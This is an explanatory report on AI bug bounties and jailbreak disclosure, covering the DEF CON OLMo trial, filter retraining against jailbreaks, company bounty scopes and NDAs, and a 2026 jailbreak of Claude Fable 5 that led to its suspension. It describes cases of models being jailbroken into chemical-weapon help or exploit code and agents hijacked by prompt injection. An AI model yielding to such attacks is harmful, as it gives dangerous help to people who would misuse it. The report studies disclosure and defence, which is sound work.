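In August 2024 McGregor and colleagues tested Cattell and colleagues' ideas at DEF CON, a hacking conference, by offering bounties for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show that the model's behaviour contradicted its *model card*, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had made the card's claims too ambitious so that participants could find many contradictions.

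One participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice, and then showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up. In response, the organisers added a sentence to the card excluding legal advice. The institute had already excluded it in another document, which the participants had not received.

So the report led to a change in the model's stated purpose, but OLMo could still give legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the court-brief incidents. That seems optimistic, since the wording helps only people who read the card. A software maker can also document a limitation and leave the code alone, but a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot list them all in advance.

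The OLMo judges faced difficult decisions even with a clear rule against harmful answers. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, which the judges could not know. Others were illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another. For some reports, the judges needed specialist knowledge, such as whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance.

### Can jailbreaks be repaired?

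*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that a model's decisions depend on statistical boundaries it learned from data. Developers cannot simply find the boundary between safe and harmful requests and correct it by hand, so they retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict who can use it. Filters let companies respond to a new jailbreak without fully retraining the model, but Quanta Magazine (2025) reported a mathematical argument that systems protected this way can never be completely safe.

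Some flaws in AI products can be fixed like ordinary software bugs. At DEF CON, the judges discovered that OLMo's separate safety filter, WildGuard, had a more permissive setting than they expected. When the filter caught a harmful request, the system instructed OLMo to refuse but did not guarantee that it would. Changing that setting would be a self-contained fix.

Jailbreaks are the disputed case. Google gave three reasons for excluding them when it launched its AI bounty in 2023. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify. A model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so repairing them all may be impossible. Google has also said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

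Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute that last claim in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after defenders have seen a few examples. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) supports them with an experiment. The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak to attack three language models, each with a filter on its inputs. They then took one successful example of each kind and used a language model to write many imitations aimed at different harmful requests. Training the filter on these imitations cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average, and of altered versions not used in training by 93.6%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests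 than before.

When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded. Training it with the full set of imitations cut that to about 1.3%.

These results come from a benchmark, and the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew about the defence might design new attacks to get around it. A cut of 93.6% also means that about one in sixteen of the previously successful attacks still succeeds. An attack that had worked half the time would now work about 3% of the time, but 100 independent attempts would still have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

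The method also depends on the company learning of the jailbreak in time, which is why Peng and colleagues recommend bounties. It is least suitable when a single answer could do grave harm, because the damage may be done before the company has an example to learn from. In such cases, a paid report from an honest researcher is far more useful than an example collected from a real attack.

Google is probably right that nobody can fix every jailbreak, but software bounties don't promise to remove every bug either. The experiment shows that a report about one jailbreak can help stop many others. Companies could also use this approach to identify duplicate reports, by treating two jailbreaks as the same if a filter trained on the first also blocks the second. Google's point about the user's own session is reasonable for rude language, but not for weapons instructions, which a user can use to harm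 other people.

Google planned to give researchers grants to study jailbreaks, including how to classify their impact and identify duplicates. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but runs separate campaigns for certain harms. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI asked invited researchers to find one universal jailbreak that would work on ten biological and chemical safety questions. Such a specific target avoids much of the argument over which reports are valid.

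### One flaw in several companies' models

A jailbreak can work on models from companies that share no code. 0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla founded for generative AI, lists one low-severity jailbreak as affecting OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 2 and three versions of Google's Gemini. If the researcher had told only Google, the other two companies might not have known their models had the same weakness.

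In software security, CERT/CC has decades of experience coordinating repairs when a flaw, such as Meltdown or Spectre, affects several makers' products. AI researchers mostly have to do this coordination themselves. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that they differed in their categories and the information they collected. OpenAI's security bounty form had seven fields, while MITRE's form for AI incidents had 53. Researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models often had to complete several such forms.

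Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool, to send one report to every organisation that needs it. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release in July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One intended route is through CERT/CC, whose experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE numbers, though it isn't clear how often a jailbreak would qualify for one under the current definition.

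### Harms that no single output shows

Suppose a company promises in a model card that half the doctors in its image generator's pictures will be women. A user asks for ten doctors and gets seven men. A balanced generator would produce seven or more men in about 17% of such tests, so the result is weak evidence of bias. If 700 out of 1,000 pictures showed men, chance would be an implausible explanation, even though each picture could be a good picture of a doctor.

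A bounty hunter can demonstrate a data theft with one example, but a flaw such as bias shows up only across many outputs. Cattell and colleagues point to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Investigative journalists found evidence of racial bias in its predictions, which a single wrong prediction could not have shown.

Reports about patterns are also easy to get wrong. Someone can run a fair model many times and submit only the outputs that look biased. The company can just as easily reject a valid report by claiming that its own data show no bias, and outsiders usually cannot check that claim.

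### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues designed their proposal with these problems in mind. It begins with a fuller model card that covers the whole product, including its filters. The card states the product's *intent*, with measurable targets where possible, and its *scope*, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix soon. In one example, the card for a malware detector specifies a false-alarm rate of 0.001.

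A person who finds a flaw submits inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the model card. The developer checks whether the examples support the claim, then whether the behaviour violates the card. It may ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the developer's confidential data to decide whether the rejection was fair. Software is meant to confirm the examples and repeat the test on later versions of the model, in case the flaw returns.

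The developer still writes the card, so it could avoid valid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which brings widespread uses into scope even if the card never mentioned them. But they don't say how many users make a use common. They also acknowledge that model cards have no shared standard, and developers would have to be willing to show the panel their data and accept its decisions.

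The DEF CON trial tested parts of this process. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 in bounties. The judges sent most submissions back at the first check, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure and no wider pattern. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the $50 prize, so the judges stopped accepting single jailbreaks at the end of the first day.

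One security engineer found both the original standard and the later change frustrating. After several discussions with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350. His progress is encouraging, but an online bounty with thousands of participants could hardly give everyone that much personal help.

The trial also provided little evidence about the independent panel. The judges came from the Allen Institute and an affiliated safety organisation, and volunteers helped participants make their case. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking AI companies to let an independent expert hear appeals.

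## Did the companies set up the programmes they promised, and what do these cover?

All seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 had some kind of bug bounty for their AI systems by the end of 2024. Most of the later signatories had published no evidence of one. The existing programmes pay much more readily for reports of break-ins and data leaks than for reports of dangerous or false answers.

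### Scoring the signatories

Wang and colleagues compared the 16 signatories' conduct with their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had added its AI systems to an existing bug bounty, and answered each question for every company, producing 480 scores. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had done what the question asked. The researchers didn't count press reports, leaks or outside analyses.

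Two researchers scored each question separately, and the whole team then settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. The team attributes many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

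The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The bounty pledge had the second-lowest average of the eight commitments, at 34.4%. Eight companies scored zero on it: Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

Each of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 earned at least one of the two points available for the bounty pledge, while Adobe was the only later signatory to earn any. The July group also scored higher across all the commitments, averaging 69% compared with 45% for the eight companies that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better fit what the first group was already doing.

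The 34.4% average understates how well the companies kept the pledge as worded. The pledge lets a company either create a new bounty or extend an existing one, but Wang and colleagues gave one point for each, so a company that did only one scored 50%. Adobe, for example, met the second option by extending its existing bounty to Firefly, its image generator. If either option is enough, public evidence indicates that eight of the 16 companies kept the pledge.

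Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned both points, one for extending an existing programme and one for creating a new one. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta earned only the first, and Inflection earned only the second.

A point also does not show that the pledge changed what a company did. OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, three months before it signed. Fortune (2023) reported soon after the launch that the programme had already identified 14 flaws and paid an average of $1,287.50, although most rewards were between $200 and $300. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report within about six months of making a commitment, partly so that the public can see what it led them to do differently.

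### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. It does not prove that a company broke its promise, or even that it had no bounty. Salesforce had one and cited it as proof of keeping the pledge, but never said that it covered the company's AI systems. Scale AI had offered prizes for contributions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions for AI models. The pledge does mention prizes, but Scale AI's did not reward anyone for reporting a weakness.

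The companies had promised to report publicly on their models, but not otherwise to publish evidence of what they did. A company may also have good reason to keep some measures private, such as how it protects its model weights. Silence about a bounty is harder to defend, because researchers can't respond to an offer they don't know about. Wang and colleagues therefore found the low scores on this pledge especially surprising.

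Some of the companies with a zero could still have a private programme. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found ten AI companies that disclosed the scope of their bug bounties only to invited researchers.

The scoring also treated some companies inconsistently. Palantir received full marks by default for protecting model weights because, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, it did not develop frontier models. They gave it zero for the bounty pledge, even though that pledge also covers only "systems within scope" and Palantir arguably had none.

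### Scores for the research pledge

The signatories did better on the research pledge, with an average of 55%, but the four questions behind that figure have little to do with research on societal risks:

| Question | Companies that earned the point (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Does the company empower its trust and safety team? | 2 |
| Does it advance AI safety research? | 12 |
| Does it advance privacy? | 10 |
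| Does it protect children? | 11 |

Only Google and Inflection earned the point for trust and safety teams. Both had made these teams' assessments part of launching a model and had authorised the teams to act against malicious users. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, missed this point because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team, although it had created a Safety and Security Committee.

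On the safety research question, Wang and colleagues gave Adobe no point for its published research on fairness in AI because they did not consider it safety research. Yet fairness is close to what the pledge's heading describes. They gave OpenAI the point for its Preparedness Framework, a company policy for managing severe risks. Both decisions follow the wording of the pledge, so a company could earn full marks without studying discrimination.

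The vague wording also limits what the points mean. Wang and colleagues note that protecting children could mean stopping a model from producing sexual images of them or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. The 55% therefore shows that most signatories did something under most of these headings, but it is weak evidence that they gave societal risks any priority.

### The rest of the industry

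The 16 signatories are a small part of the AI industry. Piao and colleagues looked at 264 companies that Gartner, a market research firm, lists as suppliers in nine categories of AI product. For each company they searched bounty platforms, the web and the company's own site for a way to report flaws.

Researchers found no channel for reporting flaws, not even an e-mail address, at 96 of the companies studied (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a disclosure programme without payment, and 8% provided only a dedicated address or similar channel. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

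Companies that develop models did much better than the rest. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% addressed AI flaws or listed AI products as eligible. Data science and machine-learning platforms did worst, with 68% having no channel. Piao and colleagues note that many of these products are harder for an attacker to reach than a chatbot on the open internet, so the gap may matter less than it appears.

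A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it in practice. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has no section on AI flaws in its policy, but it fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection make its agent run an attacker's code. Such a flaw suits an ordinary disclosure process because it has a clear victim and a definite fix. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, another firm that hosts bounties, have also added AI categories to their reporting forms. A researcher can therefore report an AI flaw to a company that has never decided whether it accepts such reports, but won't know whether the report will earn any money.

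### Which AI flaws the policies accept

Where policies did mention AI flaws, Piao and colleagues recorded whether they accepted or excluded each kind:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that took a position | Policies that accepted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
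| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

These shares come from the study's counts, which don't match the 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucinations given in places in its text.

These percentages are based on few policies. If one more of the 11 companies had accepted jailbreak reports, the share would have risen from 27% to 36%. The percentages also leave out the many companies that took no position. The three companies that accept jailbreak reports are about 1% of the full 264.

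The difference between the top and bottom of the table is still large. Companies are much more willing to accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as the rule that one customer may not read another's files, than reports of flaws in what a model tells its user. Prompt injection falls in between because it can lead to an ordinary data theft or only to a silly reply.

Companies gave these reasons for their exclusions: the problem had no demonstrable impact (eight policies), the behaviour was normal for a language model (seven), researchers could not reproduce the problem reliably (five), the risk was low enough to accept (four), and no patch was possible (two). OpenAI has argued that model security issues are a poor fit for bounties because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

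These are reasonable objections to many individual reports, but self-interest probably plays a part too. Someone who extracts a model takes valuable property from the company that built it, which Piao and colleagues think is why nearly every policy that mentions extraction accepts reports of it. Invented facts and harmful answers mostly hurt users or other people, so a company that considered only its own losses would choose a scope close to the one in this table.

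The exclusions also cover the kinds of harm reported most often in the news. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 incidents involving these companies in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents, and misinformation for 15%. Privacy breaches, which the policies usually cover, accounted for 11%. OpenAI appeared in more misinformation incidents than any other company, yet its policy treats false outputs as strictly out of scope.

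Piao and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in this comparison. The database relies on press reports and public submissions, so it collects embarrassing chatbot answers and misses security holes that a company repaired quietly. The true share of security problems is probably higher. But the database provides no evidence that the flaws that the programmes exclude are rare or harmless.

Companies have been changing their bounty rules quickly. Tripadvisor was the first in the study to mention AI, when it excluded AI from its rules in December 2018. Seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Three of the companies most welcoming to AI reports say they follow frameworks such as the White House commitments. The promises may have encouraged some of these changes, but most of the companies involved had not signed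 any, and ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 gave all of them a reason to reconsider their rules.

### The largest developers in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent assessment of nine large developers. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to grade the companies on it. In risk assessment, which covered bounties and five other subjects, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while the other four companies failed. The experts did not grade bounties separately, so the institute's evidence on each programme is more useful here than the grades.

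The institute found no public bounty at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Two years earlier in Seoul, Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai, had promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws. Either company could have a private programme.

The main programmes at the other five companies compare as follows. The details for Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI come from the institute's evidence. OpenAI's programmes have changed since that evidence was collected.

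| Programme | What it covers | Main limits | Pay | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security holes in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | False or harmful outputs alone do not qualify | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Open to outsiders; OpenAI lists confirmed CVEs |
| OpenAI, safety | AI abuse and safety risks, such as hijacked agents | Excludes jailbreaks; agent hijacking must work at least half the time | Depends on severity | Open to outsiders |
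| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | One kind of harm, on named models | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success | Private; the spring 2026 round required an NDA |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions; security holes | Safety rewards cover only biological questions | Up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak | Private; requires an NDA |
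| Google | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Excludes jailbreaks; Google Cloud has separate rules | Up to $20,000, adjusted for report quality | Open; finders choose when to publish but must give notice |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | Other model behaviour does not qualify | $500 to $30,000 | Open; finders must give Meta reasonable time to investigate |
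| xAI | Ordinary security holes, including in the Grok API | Excludes model behaviour and AI safety | $100 to $20,000 | On HackerOne; findings stay confidential until the report closes |

An API lets other companies' software use a model. xAI's rules date from March 2025 and its payment figures from May 2025, so both may be out of date.

The index's summary praises Meta because its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors", but the index's detailed evidence describes a programme that is restricted to privacy and security and had not been updated since Meta released Muse Spark, its first model after the Llama series. The detailed evidence is safer to rely on because it cites Meta's published scope.

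Microsoft is not in the index. Piao and colleagues placed it among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports, and it had changed its AI rules more often than any other company they studied. Most of those changes concerned how it judges flaws and how much it pays for them. Microsoft grades AI flaws on a separate severity scale and defines terms such as adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that makes a model give a wildly unexpected result, so researchers can better judge in advance whether a finding will count.

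### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI set up a security bug bounty that initially offered rewards of $200 to $20,000, according to the company. By March 2025 it had rewarded 209 reports, about nine a month, and OpenAI had raised the maximum reward to $100,000, as eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported.

OpenAI again raised the most a researcher could earn from one report, this time to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The base maximum stayed at $100,000 for exceptional findings, and bonuses for clear reports and returning researchers make up the rest. Other critical flaws in the main products earn up to $30,000. These changes suit the small group of professional bug hunters who, in the study of Google's programme, responded most strongly to higher pay. OpenAI's typical reward for medium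 and more serious flaws also rose more than fourfold.

OpenAI is fairly open about confirmed security flaws. In its policy on CVE numbers, it promises to publish a list of them and give credit to finders who want it. Outsiders can at least count the listed flaws and see what they were.

The safety bounty accepts some problems that the security bounty rejects. gend.co's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, a summary by an AI vendor, says that OpenAI excludes general ways around its content rules if they only produce rude language or information that is easy to find elsewhere. OpenAI may still consider a problem outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a definite fix. The requirement for a definite fix could exclude reports of serious harm with no obvious repair, which are among the reports the public would most want a company to receive.

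OpenAI has a separate bounty for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) accepted applications from 23 April to 22 June and covered only GPT-5.5 in one desktop product. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that worked on all five of its biological safety questions. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a continuing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000.

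The spring contest did not guarantee any payment for a second universal jailbreak found a day after the first, even if it exposed a different weakness. This made the contest a poor way to count universal jailbreaks and gave applicants reason to worry about how many others were taking part. Anthropic's offer of up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak avoids this problem.

### The same flaw at five companies

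Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for dangerous biological questions that works on models from all five companies in the table. OpenAI might pay her $50,000 and Anthropic $35,000, if both have admitted her to their private programmes. Google, Meta and xAI would owe her nothing under their published rules, although a user could do as much harm with their models as with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

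Suppose she also finds a flaw that lets her read other customers' private conversations. All five companies have a programme that could reward it, and at OpenAI an exceptional case could earn more than three times as much as the biological jailbreak. She may earn the most by spending her time on the privacy flaw, even if she thinks the jailbreak is more dangerous.

Piao and colleagues found that none of the 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary one. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws, and four paid less. The top reward in Google's main programme is about five times the $20,000 maximum for its AI products.

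Bounties do not have to match the danger of a flaw exactly. A company might get all the jailbreak reports it can use for $50,000, especially if the researchers care about the subject or want recognition. An attacker who finds a serious security hole may have buyers offering much more. But researchers who depend on bounty income have no reason to look for flaws that earn no reward.

### Does a programme that excludes jailbreaks keep the pledge?

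Google and Meta can make a good case that they kept the 2023 pledge. It allowed companies to add AI products to their existing bounties, which both did, and the phrase "unsafe behaviors" does not apply to that option. Every bounty excludes something, and a company that invited reports it could not act on would waste its own time and the researchers'.

Bug bounty programmes limited to data leaks and faulty permissions arguably fall short of the pledge, whose purpose seems to have been to catch what red-teaming missed. The red-teaming commitment mostly concerns how a model behaves, so these programmes cover the wrong problems. On this reading, a company that accepts reports about the software around the model but rejects reports about the model itself has not really included an AI system in its bounty.

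xAI's rules show how far the literal reading can stretch. They list the Grok API as eligible but exclude Grok's behaviour and any AI safety issue. xAI did not sign the American commitments, but a signatory with identical rules could have claimed to "include AI systems" in its bounty. The company did sign the Seoul text, which refers to "issues and vulnerabilities". Its programme covers the vulnerabilities, and it is hard to see what the word "issues" adds if model behaviour doesn't count.

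Google's and Meta's programmes exclude jailbreaks but still cover some unsafe model behaviour, Google's more than Meta's. Someone who finds that a planted message can make a Google product take harmful actions in a user's account can earn one of the programme's highest rewards. Meta's rules cover a model that reveals its training data, but not one that gives dangerous advice.

Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to satisfying the stricter reading, because they pay for jailbreaks in biology, where a single answer could do great harm. The pledge does not require a programme to be open to everyone. However, these rewards cover only biology, and the first commitment is not limited to biological misuse. Someone who finds a reliable way to get a model's help with large-scale fraud has a much weaker claim to payment from either company.

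The literal reading is the fairer test of whether a company broke its word, because the companies agreed to that text. Google's and Meta's programmes pass that test. The stricter reading is closer to what the White House told the public, that outsiders would have a way to get problems found and fixed after release.

The practical excuse for excluding jailbreaks has also weakened since 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that a company can define a narrow target, set a reward and judge the results. Bounties could also cover bias, although it is harder to demonstrate from a single output. Skyscanner, a travel search company that signed neither set of commitments, gives bounty hunters an example query to help them test its AI for bias.

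## What happens to a report after a researcher sends it?

When a report arrives, the company decides whether to answer, how severe the flaw is, when to repair it and what the finder may publish. Some companies have made promises about these decisions for ordinary security holes. In the May 2026 rules of its security bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, investigate it promptly and repair a confirmed flaw as far as is feasible. It supports the finder's right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing. It also promises, both in these rules and in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, never to stop finders from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

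Even under these rules, Anthropic keeps most of the control. It alone decides whether a vulnerability exists, it sets no deadline for fixing it, and it asks finders to tell nobody until it gives written confirmation. The rules also exclude jailbreaks, and someone who finds one usually has far weaker promises to rely on.

### Reports without an answer

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a safety researcher, e-mailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, using the address that the company's bounty rules give for problems with model behaviour. His report included screenshots of the company's model giving detailed help with a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in their August 2026 essay that he received only an automated reply.

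This doesn't prove that nobody at xAI read the report, since a company can fix a flaw without telling the person who found it. But Barton-Cooper could not know whether the flaw was still dangerous, or when it would be safe to discuss it. A single report also can't show how often this happens.

Google directs people who find jailbreaks to the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the jailbreak that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. On a separate form for illegal content, Google warns that submitting a report does not guarantee any action.

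Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. The essay therefore goes too far in claiming that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons.

Gleave's experience is less bleak than Barton-Cooper's. His organisation, FAR.AI, tests models before release for several developers, including OpenAI, and he knows people at others. He reports that companies listen to him but dispute the severity of his findings, choose their own dates for updating safeguards and don't guarantee they will act. His work gives him direct knowledge of the problem, but also a possible interest in the solution, because the independent body he proposes would need outside specialists to check findings. However, the companies' published terms confirm much of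 what the essay says about their contracts.

### Does fear of lawsuits discourage answers?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some of the silence may be deliberate. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter a developer from documenting its models' risks, because such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Negligence is roughly a failure to take reasonable care, so a plaintiff would want to show that the company knew of the danger. If nobody at the company assesses a jailbreak report, there will be no internal memo describing the flaw as critical for a plaintiff to use.

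The essay cites SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 and backed away after a public backlash, while Anthropic lobbied against it from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that it cared about its legal exposure, but not that any company has left a report unanswered for that reason.

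Ignoring a report also creates a legal risk. A plaintiff could use the finder's dated copy, and any automated reply as evidence that the report arrived, to argue that the company was warned and did nothing. Staying silent only lets the company avoid putting its own judgement of the flaw's severity in writing. Fear of liability therefore seems to explain vague or unpublished severity grades better than it explains unanswered e-mails.

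### What the biology contracts forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic assess the jailbreaks sent to their private biology bounties, but participants sign strict NDAs. OpenAI's NDA for its spring 2026 contest covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and OpenAI still requires an NDA in the programme that replaced the contest.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need the company's express consent to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or details of the models and safeguards they tested. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish the data they submit.

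Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the lack of an end date. Coordinated disclosure in software traditionally had one, and researchers could still privately warn other affected parties while they waited. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

Such secrecy is the exception, even at these companies. Nine of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined allowed public disclosure, including the security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The strict NDAs apply to the biology bounties, where the public has the most at stake and the information is also the most dangerous.

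The contracts cause particular trouble when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose a researcher submits one to Anthropic and then discovers that it also works on Google's Gemini. She found Gemini's weakness through her own tests, but warning Google could mean disclosing the method she submitted to Anthropic, whose terms forbid her to share it outside the programme without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call her legal position ambiguous. The same ambiguity affects anyone who wants to claim rewards from both OpenAI and Anthropic for one jailbreak.

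Participants also can't see how the companies grade their work. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to score how detailed and accurate the model's harmful answers are. Anthropic decides what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI's awards for partial success are also discretionary. A researcher who thinks her grade is too low can't compare it with the criteria, and her NDA makes it hard to ask an outside expert for a second opinion.

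Companies like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks, so they have a reason to rate successful attacks as less serious than they are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave document no case of a company knowingly doing this, but under the present terms an outsider would have little chance of discovering one.

### How much secrecy does safety require?

The companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anyone who copies a working biological jailbreak could use it to get dangerous instructions, and the company needs time to improve its filters. Even after it does, an altered version of the jailbreak may still work, or the original may work on another company's model. Publishing an entire rubric could also be harmful, because if it listed the facts that make an answer about a pathogen accurate, it would give readers part of the answer.

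Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that harmful outputs and full prompts should stay secret. They want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed waiting period ends, and to be able to warn governments and other affected companies. This limited embargo deals with most of the danger, because an attacker needs the prompt itself and gains much less from learning that one existed.

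When Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software, it already aims to share details publicly after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is released. It makes exceptions for compelling security reasons.

A disclosure deadline puts less pressure on an AI company than on a software maker. Someone who finds a software flaw can threaten to publish the full details when the deadline passes, but no responsible researcher would publish a working biological jailbreak. She could announce only that the company had left a serious flaw unfixed. That would still embarrass the company, especially if its competitors had already fixed the same flaw.

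### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, two AI models went off the market because of a disagreement about how severe one jailbreak was. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

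The US government learned of Amazon's report and, on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

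The company then tested whether Fable had given Amazon's researchers anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models the company tested, including two from OpenAI, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and access to both models returned by the next day.

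Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. It says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But even if Anthropic was right about the risk, it had no agreed scale to support its case. Normally only the company judges how severe a jailbreak is, but here the government made its own judgement and acted on it within three days of the release.

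### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

On 30 June Anthropic also announced a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it, the programme is open to anyone and requires no NDA, but pays nothing. Its terms are much closer to those of Anthropic's security bounty than to those of its biology bounty:

| Anthropic programme | Can the finder publish? | Can the finder tell other companies? | Payment |
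|---|---|---|---|
| Security bounty | Yes, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic | Yes, about similar flaws in their services | Yes |
| Biology jailbreak bounty | Only with consent, even after a repair | No clear right to do so | Up to $35,000 |
| Fable 5 cyber jailbreak programme | Yes, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic | Yes | None |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two jailbreak programmes to outside pressure, not to the severity of the risk. The timing supports their explanation, since Anthropic launched the open programme just after the government forced it to suspend Fable. But there is also a practical reason to treat biology differently. Nobody can patch a pathogen the way a software maker can patch a vulnerability that a jailbroken model reveals.

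That justifies keeping the model's biological answers secret. It doesn't explain why a researcher can freely warn another company about a cyber jailbreak but may need permission for a biological one. If biological jailbreaks are more dangerous, the other company needs the warning even more.

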